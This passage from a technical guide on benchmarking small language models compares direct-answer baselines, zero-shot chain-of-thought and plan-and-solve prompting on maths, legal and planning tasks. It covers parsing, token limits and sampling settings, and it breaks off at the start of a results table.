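The formula worked well for Qwen4-Max, the closed commercial model. Its MATH-500 gain was 16.0 points over the forced baseline and 2.7 points over the requested one (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). It gave long replies to 79% of the questions, so the corrected gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, which is inside that interval. The assumption about long answers fits this model, since all 80 of its long replies in the judge's sample contained a reasoning step.

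The formula fits many small models less well. Ministral 3 8B, which the researchers ran separately from the 29, solved 22.1% of MATH-500 problems when forced to answer directly, 33.6% when asked to, and 81.5% with chain-of-thought. When asked for a direct answer, it gave a long reply 31% of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 59.4 × 0.69 = 41.0 points over the requested baseline, but the measured gain was 47.9 because the long replies helped less than full chain-of-thought would have. The same is true of the typical model in the panel, whose long replies on MATH-500 closed only 47% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy.

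The correction is therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating a particular gain. On MATH-500, ranking by forced gain ordered 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently from ranking by requested gain, while ranking by corrected gain ordered 24 differently. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number of differently ordered pairs from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

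On HotpotQA it did not help. Many answers there are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of the long replies. Chain-of-thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points. The two baselines still ordered 21% of the pairs differently, because the gains were so close together that small shifts reordered them.

Planning tasks probably have the same problem. The four-move Blocksworld plan from the previous section (unstack red, put it down, pick up blue, stack blue on red) can exceed 16 tokens even without any explanation. An evaluator should set the limit by the longest answer the task requires, as Ariel and colleagues did when they allowed 64 tokens on HotpotQA. The evaluator should also count the words before the first move instead of the length of the whole reply. Even then, a forced plan is not quite a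 direct answer, because the model can use the moves it has already written when choosing the next one.

### Showing answer-only examples

Another way to discourage reasoning is to put a few example questions before the real one, each followed only by its answer. When Ariel and colleagues did this with five examples, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

The effect of the examples on accuracy depended on the baseline. Under the requested baseline, the examples lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points because they stopped many models that would otherwise have reasoned from doing so. Under the forced baseline, the models had no room to reason anyway, and the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Ranking the models by their gain from the examples put 181 of 406 pairs in a different order under the two baselines.

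Examples also show the model the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, they raised accuracy by 21.7 points when answers had to be in the requested format, but by only 1.4 points when correct answers in other formats also counted. If the baseline has no examples, a planner could show the same kind of gain just by following the answer format more often.

Evaluators can also combine methods. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the model answer-only examples and begins its reply with "Answer:", which should suppress written reasoning more reliably than examples alone. But if the chain-of-thought prompt has no examples, the two prompts differ in both examples and reasoning, and the evaluator can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the reasoning.

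### Scoring options by probability

On multiple-choice problems, an evaluator can score the options without having the model generate any text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator with access to the weights can pick the option with the highest probability. Evaluators usually score an option of several tokens by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses this method for open-weight models and divides each sum by the option's length.

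Dividing by the number of tokens matters because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.4 each and another has four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The products are 0.16 and 0.0625, so the short option has the higher raw score even though the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the long one.

An evaluator can also turn a constraint puzzle into a multiple-choice question. *MastermindEval* (2025) does this with the code-breaking game Mastermind. In one version the wrong options are random codes, and in a harder one each wrong option differs from the right code by one symbol. For the talk puzzle, the evaluator could offer A, D, B, C alongside three other orders, including the two that break only the rule about D.

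Giving the model answer options makes guessing much easier, and the model only has to recognize the order instead of constructing it. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions with and without options, with thinking mode off, and it solved 77.8% with them and 52.6% without. Subtracting a multiple-choice baseline from a chain-of-thought score on open questions would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of seeing the options.

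Probability scoring can also fail when the model doesn't start its reply by naming an option, because many evaluators read only the first token. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is C", the first-token probabilities of the four letters are nearly meaningless. Even a reply that begins with "A" may not be choosing option A, since it could continue "A possible answer could be C".

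Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how much first-token scoring can understate the accuracy of eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% with this method. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised this to 70.2%, and starting the reply with a sentence that leads into the answer raised it to 72.1%. The weights were the same throughout, so a method compared with the 33.9% baseline could gain 38 points without improving the model's knowledge.

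On LogiQA, a set of civil-service logic questions, the eight models scored between 26.1% and 40.6%, even with the start of the reply written for them. Guessing gives 25%, so small models' direct answers to such questions are often little better than guesses.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure and a way to detect it. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question instead. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

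Rescaling those five tiny probabilities to sum to one still gives a normal-looking forecast, but across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" made them better than chance.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probability of all the options before trusting a score, and they treat a median total below one half as a warning sign. They also warn about options that begin with the same token. In the talk puzzle, "A, D, B, C" and "A, B, C, D" both start with A, so the first token can't distinguish them. Numbers are safer than letters as option labels, because the talks are already named A to D.

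Some benchmarks avoid these problems by having the model write its answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does so because probabilities are unavailable for several commercial models and probability-based scores depend on how the options split into tokens. But its prompt lets the model reason before answering, so its results can't serve as a direct-answer baseline.

### What forcing does to a model

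Forcing removes most written reasoning, but it also makes the model continue a reply it did not begin, which can help or hurt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the larger models in Ariel and colleagues' panel, gave long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer. It solved 36.2% that way and 50.7% when forced. Any reasoning in the requested answers should have raised the first score, so it can't explain why forcing did better. Perhaps the opening of the box led the model into a format it knew well from training.

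Other models did badly when Lei and colleagues began their replies with "The answer is" and an open box, then let them continue until they stopped on their own. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, left the box empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable in 32.6% of its replies. Qwen3-4B always filled the box with a usable answer, but in 17.9% of its replies it later wrote a different answer in another box. In those replies, the first box holds a guess that the model later revised, so the score can depend on whether the evaluator marks the first answer or the last.

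A model can also write some of its reasoning inside the box. In one reply, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" there. A 16-token limit cuts off most calculations, though perhaps not the shortest.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models can distinguish text inserted into their replies from their own text more often than chance. Those experiments used preferences and long transcripts, so they provide little evidence about a small model given a four-word opening.

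An evaluator can check whether forcing a direct answer has side effects by comparing requested and forced accuracy on questions where the requested reply was short. Neither answer contains much reasoning on these questions, so a large difference suggests that forcing itself changed the accuracy. For the median model in Ariel and colleagues' panel, the difference was 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GSM8K. Yes/no questions allow a similar check because models usually answer them without reasoning. In Lei and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B answered about 78% of these correctly when asked for a direct answer and 77% when forced, so forcing alone did little harm to its accuracy.

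### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should match how people will use the model. If an application will ask for a short answer and accept whatever comes back, the requested baseline is right, because any reasoning the model adds is part of what the user gets. The forced baseline is better if the application cuts replies short, or if the question is how much the written reasoning contributes. A paper that credits its gain to reasoning or planning is usually making a claim about that contribution.

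Ariel and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a team loses when it picks models using one direct-answer baseline and deploys them with another. They assumed the team can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and picks those that gain most in a small trial. If the team measures gains over forced answers but deploys the models with a request for the answer, it loses 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500, 8.8 on GSM8K and 3.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with measuring gains over requested answers. The opposite mismatch lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 points.

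If the team does not know how it will deploy the models, it can run half of the trial questions under each baseline, which takes no extra model calls. On GSM8K, a split trial of 100 questions lost 1.8 points in its worse deployment, while the better of the two single-baseline trials lost 2.8 in its worse deployment. The split trial also did better on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where the correction had failed.

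A published comparison should, if possible, report the gain from chain-of-thought over both the requested and the forced direct-answer baselines. For Qwen3-4B on Lei and colleagues' mathematics problems, those gains would be about zero and about 60 points, respectively. The comparison should also give the exact wording of the request, the opening words and token limit of the forced reply, and the share of requested answers that were long. Measuring that share takes little compute because, on the mathematics benchmarks, counting it on 50 questions gave almost the same ranking of models as the full run.

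## Running zero-shot chain-of-thought on a small model

After scoring the model's direct answers, the evaluator can run the same problems again with a one-sentence instruction to reason. Most of the decisions are about how much the model may write, how a program finds the answer in the text, and which settings the model runs with.

### Two calls for each question

Kojima and colleagues call the model twice for each question. The first prompt contains the question and the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt contains the first prompt and the model's reasoning, followed by a cue that fits the expected answer, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the cue in a few words, and a short program called the parser extracts the answer.

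For the talk puzzle, the first prompt gives the three rules, asks for the order and ends with the trigger sentence. The model might continue: "B and C form a block, and A comes before it. That leaves A, B, C, D; A, D, B, C; and D, A, B, C. D is neither first nor last, so only one of these works." The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds "Therefore, the order of the talks is". The model writes "A, D, B, C", and the validator accepts it.

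The second call matters here because the reasoning mentions three orders. A parser that took the first order in the reasoning would return A, B, C, D, and one that took the last would return D, A, B, C. Both answers are wrong, even though the model solved the puzzle.

The parser still needs a rule for completions that don't give a single clear answer. Kojima and colleagues keep the first piece of text that fits the answer format, so "probably 375 and 376" becomes 375. In one of their multiple-choice examples, the model could not narrow the options down and ended with "B, C, and D", which counts as correct under their rule because the right option was B.

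The cue can change the score even more than the parser can. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. When the cue named the answer format, switching from direct answers to chain-of-thought raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large closed model, from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plain cue "The answer is", the same switch lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so the 12.7% score suggests a problem with the form of the answers.

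The models of 2022 mostly continued whatever text they received, so the sentence could go at the start of the answer. Current chat models receive the question as a user's message and write a separate reply, so the evaluator can put the sentence in the message or at the start of the reply. These are different prompts, and a published comparison should specify which one it used.

### The 2022 results and today's small models

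Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy depended on the wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. Kojima and colleagues also tested models with as few as 0.3 billion parameters, and the sentence had little effect on the small ones.

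The earlier result for small models is now out of date. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) compared direct answers with zero-shot chain-of-thought on 14 models, six of them small open-weight models. Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, scored 4.0% on MATH when it answered directly and 4.2% with chain-of-thought. The similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, released a year later, improved from 13.8% to 47.2% with chain-of-thought.

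A likely reason is that developers now train models on worked solutions. Sprague and colleagues note that models such as Llama 3.1 write out their reasoning by default on reasoning problems. In 2022, models rarely did this unless the prompt included the sentence, but current small models often do it anyway, as Qwen3-4B does on GSM8K.

### Settings that decide the score

Setting the token limit too low is the most common way to spoil a run. If a model solves 80% of the puzzles on which it finishes its reasoning, but 30% of its replies hit the limit and count as wrong, it scores 0.7 × 80% = 56%. If direct answering scores 60%, chain-of-thought appears to be 4 points worse. With a higher limit, it would probably show a gain, though of less than 20 points, because the puzzles that draw long replies tend to be the hard ones.

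The two-call procedure can hide such cut-offs. If the reasoning on the talk puzzle stops after "That leaves A, B, C, D; A, D", the cue in the second call still makes the model give an order, and the results file shows what looks like an ordinary wrong answer. The evaluator should therefore record whether each reply ended on its own or hit the length limit.

Token limits differ widely between studies. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) allowed 512 tokens for chain-of-thought, while *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed between 8,192 and 32,768, depending on the model. Even 32,768 tokens can be too few. In one experiment in the latter paper, Gemma 4 12B had to write a program that worked through a planning problem, and 51% of its calls used up the entire limit, compared with 2.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

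Some replies reach the limit because the model repeats itself. Once a sentence has appeared two or three times, copying it again becomes the most likely continuation, and a model that always picks the most likely token may never leave the loop. A presence penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, makes loops less likely, but it may hurt performance on the talk puzzle, where correct reasoning has to reuse the same four letters many times. Researchers have also repaired loops with small edits to the weights, but this produces a different model from the one being tested.

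A model can also write too much without looping. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right answer on an arithmetic problem, kept reasoning, and changed it to a wrong one. In other replies it only restated the question. Reading a few dozen replies is usually enough to find these failures, which the accuracy figure does not show.

Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

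Kojima et al., Sprague et al. and Vaddi et al. all used greedy decoding, so repeated runs should give nearly the same text. Huang et al. used the settings each model's developer recommends, with temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, and sampled one reply per question. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 130 questions correctly, sampling alone gives a single run's score a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Evaluators who sample should run each prompt several times and average the scores.

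Averaging the scores of many replies to a question is different from scoring only their most common answer, a method called self-consistency. With the same zero-shot prompt, self-consistency raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a closed model with 540 billion parameters, from 43.0% to 70.1%. A planner that takes the most common answer from many replies should therefore be compared with a chain-of-thought baseline that does the same with equally many replies.

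The last setting is thinking mode. When it is on, the model reasons at length whether or not the prompt contains the chain-of-thought sentence, so the run measures the built-in reasoning plus the effect of a small change in wording. Qwen3-8B did much better on MATH-500 in thinking mode than with the prompt, so the evaluator should run the prompt with the mode off and report thinking mode as a separate method. If thinking mode is on for the reasoning call, it should be off for the extraction call, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise the model may start reasoning again instead of stating its answer.

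### Lost and recovered answers on legal questions

Vaddi's study shows how large these effects can be on small models. Six of the nine models it covers are small and open-weight. The chain-of-thought prompt was more detailed than Kojima's sentence, with instructions to think step by step, identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles, and answer.

In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a court opinion and picks which of five legal holdings belongs there. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a contract clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The table gives accuracy in percent for the six small models, averaged over three samples of 500 questions.

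| Model | CaseHOLD: direct | CaseHOLD: chain-of-thought | ContractNLI: direct | ContractNLI: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.4 | 26.1 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.9 | 27.7 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.6 | 34.2 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 54.4 |
| Nemotron 9B | 20.3 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 54.4 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

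On CaseHOLD, chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of seven of the nine models, by 8.8 to 37.2 points on the sample that Vaddi tested for significance. Five are in the table. The other two are GPT-4o-mini, which is closed, and Qwen3-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Nemotron stayed at the level of guessing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also closed, was the only model to improve.

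Vaddi suggests that the models lost track of the multiple-choice format while they reasoned. The scoring is another possible explanation. If a reply mentioned several options, the parser took the first one, which would be A whenever the reasoning discussed the options in order, whatever the conclusion. Always returning A would score about 20%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell to 27.7%. The 512-token limit could also make the parser return an option the model had not chosen, because a reply cut off mid-discussion still contains an option letter.

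Parsing errors may explain some of the loss on CaseHOLD. Fewer than 1% of each model's answers were unreadable, but the parser accepts any option letter it finds, so it counts a cut-off reply as readable if the reply contains one. Rerunning the parser on the saved replies with a stricter rule, or adding Kojima's second call, would show how much of the loss comes from parsing. Until then, the CaseHOLD result is weak evidence that reasoning itself hurts small models.

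On ContractNLI, the format problem affected direct answers instead. Chain-of-thought raised Nemotron's score by 43.8 points on the sample tested for significance, the largest gain in the study. Nemotron's direct score of 10.1% is far below guessing because many of its direct answers contained no valid label. With chain-of-thought, it named one. Its chain-of-thought score of 54.4% is still lower than the direct scores of four of the other five small models.

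Much of the average gain on ContractNLI came from making Nemotron's answers readable. Chain-of-thought gained an average of 8.5 points across all nine models, and 4.0 excluding Nemotron. Llama 3.2 3B also scored below chance before chain-of-thought, but almost all of its answers were already readable, so its gain must have another cause.

### Where the gains concentrate

Sprague and colleagues searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of a coin or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

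Their own experiments on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. They adjusted the parser to each model and dataset to keep unreadable answers rare, so their results are less exposed to the problems in the legal study.

The table gives the gains for the six small models, in percentage points. The analytical reasoning questions come from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They resemble the talk puzzle in that the solver orders or groups things under several rules and picks one of five options. In the team allocation task, the model reads a story about several people and decides who should do which job. CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday situations.

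| Model | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | LSAT analytical reasoning | Team allocation | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.2 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.6 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +33.4 | +17.2 | −5.7 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +26.5 | +7.9 | +1.8 | +2.4 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | +24.7 | +14.9 | +1.8 | −14.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | +40.4 | +5.0 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −0.5 |

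The two columns closest to constrained reasoning show little benefit from chain-of-thought. On the LSAT questions, every small model scored between 17% and 29% with either prompt, and guessing gives 20%. The questions were too hard for these models, so their scores are weak evidence about the prompt's effect. Team allocation is more informative because most of the direct scores were between 44% and 62%, which left room for the prompt to raise or lower them. Chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of five of the six models on this task.

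A gain on MATH therefore does not show that the same prompt will help the same model with ordering puzzles. Formal structure does not guarantee a gain either, since the talk puzzle and the LSAT questions are as formal as algebra.

Later work on small models broadly supports this pattern. Ariel and colleagues, for example, found small gains on HotpotQA and large ones on mathematics. However, Vaddi's results show that outside mathematics, the measured effect on small models can be a large loss or a large gain when the answer format interferes, and in planning, the effect of reasoning depends on which part of the problem the model has to solve.

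### Separating the plan from its execution

Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of problem solving chain-of-thought improves. They split each problem into planning, which meant translating the question into a formal description, and execution, which meant working out the answer from that description. The description was a Python program for mathematics problems and a set of logical formulas for logic problems.

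They then compared five methods, all with solved examples in the prompt: a direct answer, ordinary chain-of-thought, and three methods in which the model first wrote the formal plan. In those three, the model then gave the answer at once, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to a program that computed the answer.

For the talk puzzle, the plan would be the three conditions that the validator tests. With these written down, the model could name an order immediately, test candidate orders one by one in its reply, or pass the conditions to a solver that finds the order by search.

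On many of the datasets and models, writing a plan and then answering immediately was little better than answering directly. Most of the improvement appeared when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and passing the plan to a solver usually worked better still. Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought mainly helps models carry out steps and keep track of intermediate results, which a solver does more reliably.

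If a small model mostly fails at execution, better plans from a learned planner will not help it much unless they also change how it carries out the steps. However, the experiment covered arithmetic and logic, where the formal plan nearly determines the answer. In Blocksworld, the answer is itself a plan, which the model has to find by search.

### Planning tasks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested zero-shot chain-of-thought on three large closed models, using 261 Blocksworld problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. Adding "let's think step by step" raised accuracy only slightly, from 19.1% to 21% for GPT-4-Turbo, from 10.0% to 10.3% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 3.8% to 5.0% for GPT-4.

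Solved examples with written reasoning helped only when they closely matched the test problems. Stechly and colleagues wrote several sets, from general to narrow. The most general set explained why each action was legal and what state it led to, an approach that would work in any planning domain. GPT-4 scored 6.9% with it. It scored 51.3% with examples of a procedure that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal. It scored 59.3% with examples that showed only how to build one stack from blocks on the table.

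Even then, the gains faded as the stacks grew. The examples used two or three blocks, and the test problems used three to 20. Accuracy fell sharply after a few blocks, although the procedure is the same at every size. An evaluator who shows a small model worked examples of four-talk puzzles should therefore also test it on six and eight talks.

Stechly and colleagues do not blame the failure on errors in single steps. In a related test, the task was to simplify long arithmetic expressions made of one-digit operations. Llama 3 8B and four larger models solved all 118 possible single operations, but chain-of-thought still failed on long expressions when they tested it on GPT-4-Turbo. This seems to conflict with Sprague and colleagues' emphasis on execution, unless execution includes choosing the next operation and keeping track of the expression, which a test of isolated operations leaves out.

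All three models are from 2023 or 2024, and current frontier models solve far larger Blocksworld problems. For small models, the study's main lesson is that a gain from examples may not extend to problems of a different kind or size.

Written reasoning can improve a plan without making it correct. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, studied this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model to write out its reasoning, so their results are evidence about written reasoning but not direct evidence about prompting. The training set had 4,000 problems from each of eight planning domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions.

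In one version, the model wrote out the conditions and effects of each action as it planned. On two domains absent from training, this raised the share of executable plans, in which every action is legal when it is taken, from 75.5% to 100%. The share of valid plans, which must also reach the goal, stayed at 0%.

The same reasoning reduced the share of valid plans from 35.0% to 29.5% on longer problems from the training domains, which needed 17 to 32 actions. In another version, the model restated the goal and counted the remaining steps before each action, and the share fell to 12.1%. The researchers suggest that a model trained on short plans predicts step counts within the range it has seen and then follows those counts.

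A comparison of prompts should report the rates of both valid and executable plans, because the valid rate alone would miss the improvement in the new domains and the executable rate alone would overstate it. Only valid plans should count as solutions.

### Checking steps and searching possibilities

ACPBench-Hard, by Huang and colleagues, suggests why written reasoning helps with some parts of planning and not others. The benchmark has 1,040 questions in eight equal groups. In some, the model must identify which actions are legal now, what an action would change, or where a proposed plan first breaks a rule. In others, it must identify which facts could never become true, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan.

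The talk puzzle has both kinds of question. Finding the rule that the order A, B, C, D breaks requires checking only that order, while showing that D can never be third requires ruling out every order with D third.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B, three Gemma 4 models and two Granite 3.3 models. Their chain-of-thought condition combined solved examples that showed reasoning, thinking mode, a high token limit and a separate call to extract the answer. The direct condition used answer-only examples with thinking mode off, so the difference between the two conditions cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

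To separate skill from difficulty, they used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here each model in each condition was a test-taker. A version with two abilities fitted the answers best once they penalized extra parameters:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

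θ₁ is the ability to check actions and their effects, θ₂ is the ability to reason about everything that could happen, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each ability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a strong θ₁ cannot make up for a weak θ₂.

Across all the models, the chain-of-thought condition was associated with a θ₁ that was 1.81 higher and a θ₂ that was 0.39 lower. For a question where each ability equals the matching difficulty, these changes raise the chance of success from 25% (0.5 × 0.5) to about 35% (0.86 × 0.40). If the second difficulty is instead 3 units above the model's ability, the chance rises from 2.4% to 2.8%, a difference no ordinary test would detect.

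θ₁ rose and θ₂ fell for both Granite models, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, improved from 47.8% to 62.0% overall, but with chain-of-thought prompting it correctly answered only 6.9% of the questions about actions that can never become possible. The two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, may partly reflect how the benchmark's designers divided the questions, so they are better read as a description of this test than as a general theory of planning.

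A more specific prompt did not reliably help. Asking for explicit reasoning about what is reachable raised accuracy on reachability questions for most of the Qwen models and lowered it for all three Gemma models. For Granite, accuracy rose by 7.2 points at 2 billion parameters and fell by 2.3 at 8 billion.

The answer format had a much larger effect. With chain-of-thought prompting, models correctly answered roughly 63.0% of yes/no questions about impossible actions, but 2.8% of questions that asked them to name an impossible action. A yes/no version of a constraint puzzle could therefore make a small model look far more capable than it is.

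Supplying the missing information helped when it was complete. On questions about which facts could never become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.4% without added information, 70.0% with a full list of reachable facts, and only 36.9% with about half of the list. Any planner that guides a model partway through a problem runs the same risk, since incomplete guidance can produce worse results than no guidance.

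## Running plan-and-solve on a small model

With plan-and-solve prompting, the model writes a plan before solving the problem. Wang and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 to reduce errors in zero-shot chain-of-thought. They examined 100 GSM8K problems that text-davinci-003, a closed model with 175 billion parameters, had tried to solve step by step. The model got 46 wrong, and they attributed 7 of these failures to miscalculation, 12 to a skipped step, and 27 to misreading the problem or reasoning incoherently.

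### The prompts and their first results

The basic prompt, PS, is meant to reduce skipped steps. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." The rest of the procedure is the same as for zero-shot chain-of-thought, including greedy decoding and a second call that extracts the answer.

The reminders PS+ adds about variables and intermediate results also target the miscalculations, and include the instruction to "pay attention to calculation and commonsense". In one example, the model has to find the combined weight of Grace and Alex. With PS+, it first lists Grace's weight of 125 pounds as a variable, then calculates Alex's weight as 498 pounds and adds the two to get 623 pounds.

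Neither prompt does much to reduce misreading, the most common failure. If PS+ had removed every miscalculation and skipped step and changed nothing else, accuracy on the 100 problems would have risen from 54% to 73%. Accuracy on the full GSM8K test rose by only 2.9 points. The table gives the main results in percent.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | PS | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
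| Average of six arithmetic benchmarks | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.2 | not reported | 71.9 |
| StrategyQA | 63.8 | not reported | 65.4 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 64.8 | not reported | 75.2 |
| Tracking coin flips | 96.8 | not reported | 99.6 |

PS+ beat chain-of-thought on all ten benchmarks, and it still led by 3 points on GSM8K when both methods took the most common of ten sampled answers. The instruction to plan seems to matter, because a prompt with only an instruction to extract the variables did worse than "Let's think step by step". PS+'s gains are much smaller than the 30 points that chain-of-thought added on GSM8K for an earlier model in the same family. They also come from a single closed model, so they are weak evidence of how a small open-weight model will respond.

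### Good plans and bad plans

On the talk puzzle, a model that follows the PS prompt can go wrong in the plan or in carrying it out.

Suppose the model's plan is to join B and C into a block, list every arrangement of A, D and the block, remove those in which the block comes before A, and then remove those in which D is first or last. Carried out correctly, this plan always finds the answer. But the model lists only five of the six arrangements, leaving out A, D, B, C. The remaining steps eliminate all five, and the model reports that no order works.

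Now suppose the plan is to place the talks one at a time in the order the rules mention them. The model puts A in the first slot, B after it, C immediately after B, and D in the slot that remains. It carries out every step correctly, but its answer of A, B, C, D breaks the rule about D because the plan never included a check of that rule.

The validator rejects an answer whether the plan was bad or the model carried out a good plan incorrectly, but the two failures call for different remedies. If we ignore lucky guesses, accuracy is roughly the share of puzzles for which the model writes a good plan, multiplied by the share of good plans it carries out correctly. A model that plans well on 80% of puzzles and executes 50% of those plans correctly solves 40%. Perfect planning would raise this to 50%, while raising execution to 70% with the same plans would raise it to 56%.

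An evaluator can estimate what share of errors comes from execution by hand-writing one correct plan and giving it to the model with every puzzle. If accuracy barely rises, planning was not the main obstacle.

Wang and colleagues say that users can customize the reminders in PS+ for other kinds of problem. A version for the talk puzzle could tell the model to list the rules and check each one against the final order, which would catch the mistake in the second plan. The evaluator should develop this version on practice puzzles and finalize it before running the test. If a planner beats the arithmetic version on ordering puzzles, the reason may only be that the arithmetic prompt suits them poorly.

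### Different procedures under one name

In the original version, the model writes the plan and the solution in one reply. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) splits the work into two calls. The first prompt tells the model to act as a mathematics teacher and give ideas for solving the problem without writing any expressions or answers. The second prompt contains the problem and the ideas, and tells the model to use the ideas to solve the problem.

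Using separate calls for planning and solving lets the evaluator read the plan, replace it, or have one model plan for another. However, it fixes the plan before solving starts, and the model has to process the question twice. The second prompt also ends with "Let's think step by step", so any gain over a direct answer comes from planning and chain-of-thought together.

A third version fine-tunes a model on plans and solutions, so it belongs with the learned planners in the next section.

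Even papers that use one call can run different prompts. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) labels a baseline "PS", but its prompt contains the PS+ reminders about variables and calculation, followed by a separate instruction to reason step by step. The mislabeling matters because PS+ beat PS by 3.8 points on average in the original arithmetic tests, more than the 2.5 points by which PS beat chain-of-thought. A new method that beats PS by 3 points might therefore not beat PS+.

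Papers also differ in where they put the sentence. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* puts it after the question, whereas the original prompt starts the answer with it. A paper should therefore print the full prompt and state where the sentence goes, how many calls the model made, and whether thinking mode was on.

### Planning tasks with a formal check

The best recent comparison of these prompts on planning uses closed models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) tested six prompting strategies on four such models, using 50 tasks in five domains, including Blocksworld, moving packages between cities, and assigning hospital patients to beds. Forty of the tasks are solvable, and their shortest plans have between 2 and 63 actions.

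Their plan-and-solve uses two calls. The model first sketches 4 to 10 subgoals without naming specific actions, then writes the full plan. Their chain-of-thought also uses two calls, one for free-form reasoning and one for the plan. The direct answer is a requested baseline. The table gives the percentage of solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-solve |
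|---|---|---|---|
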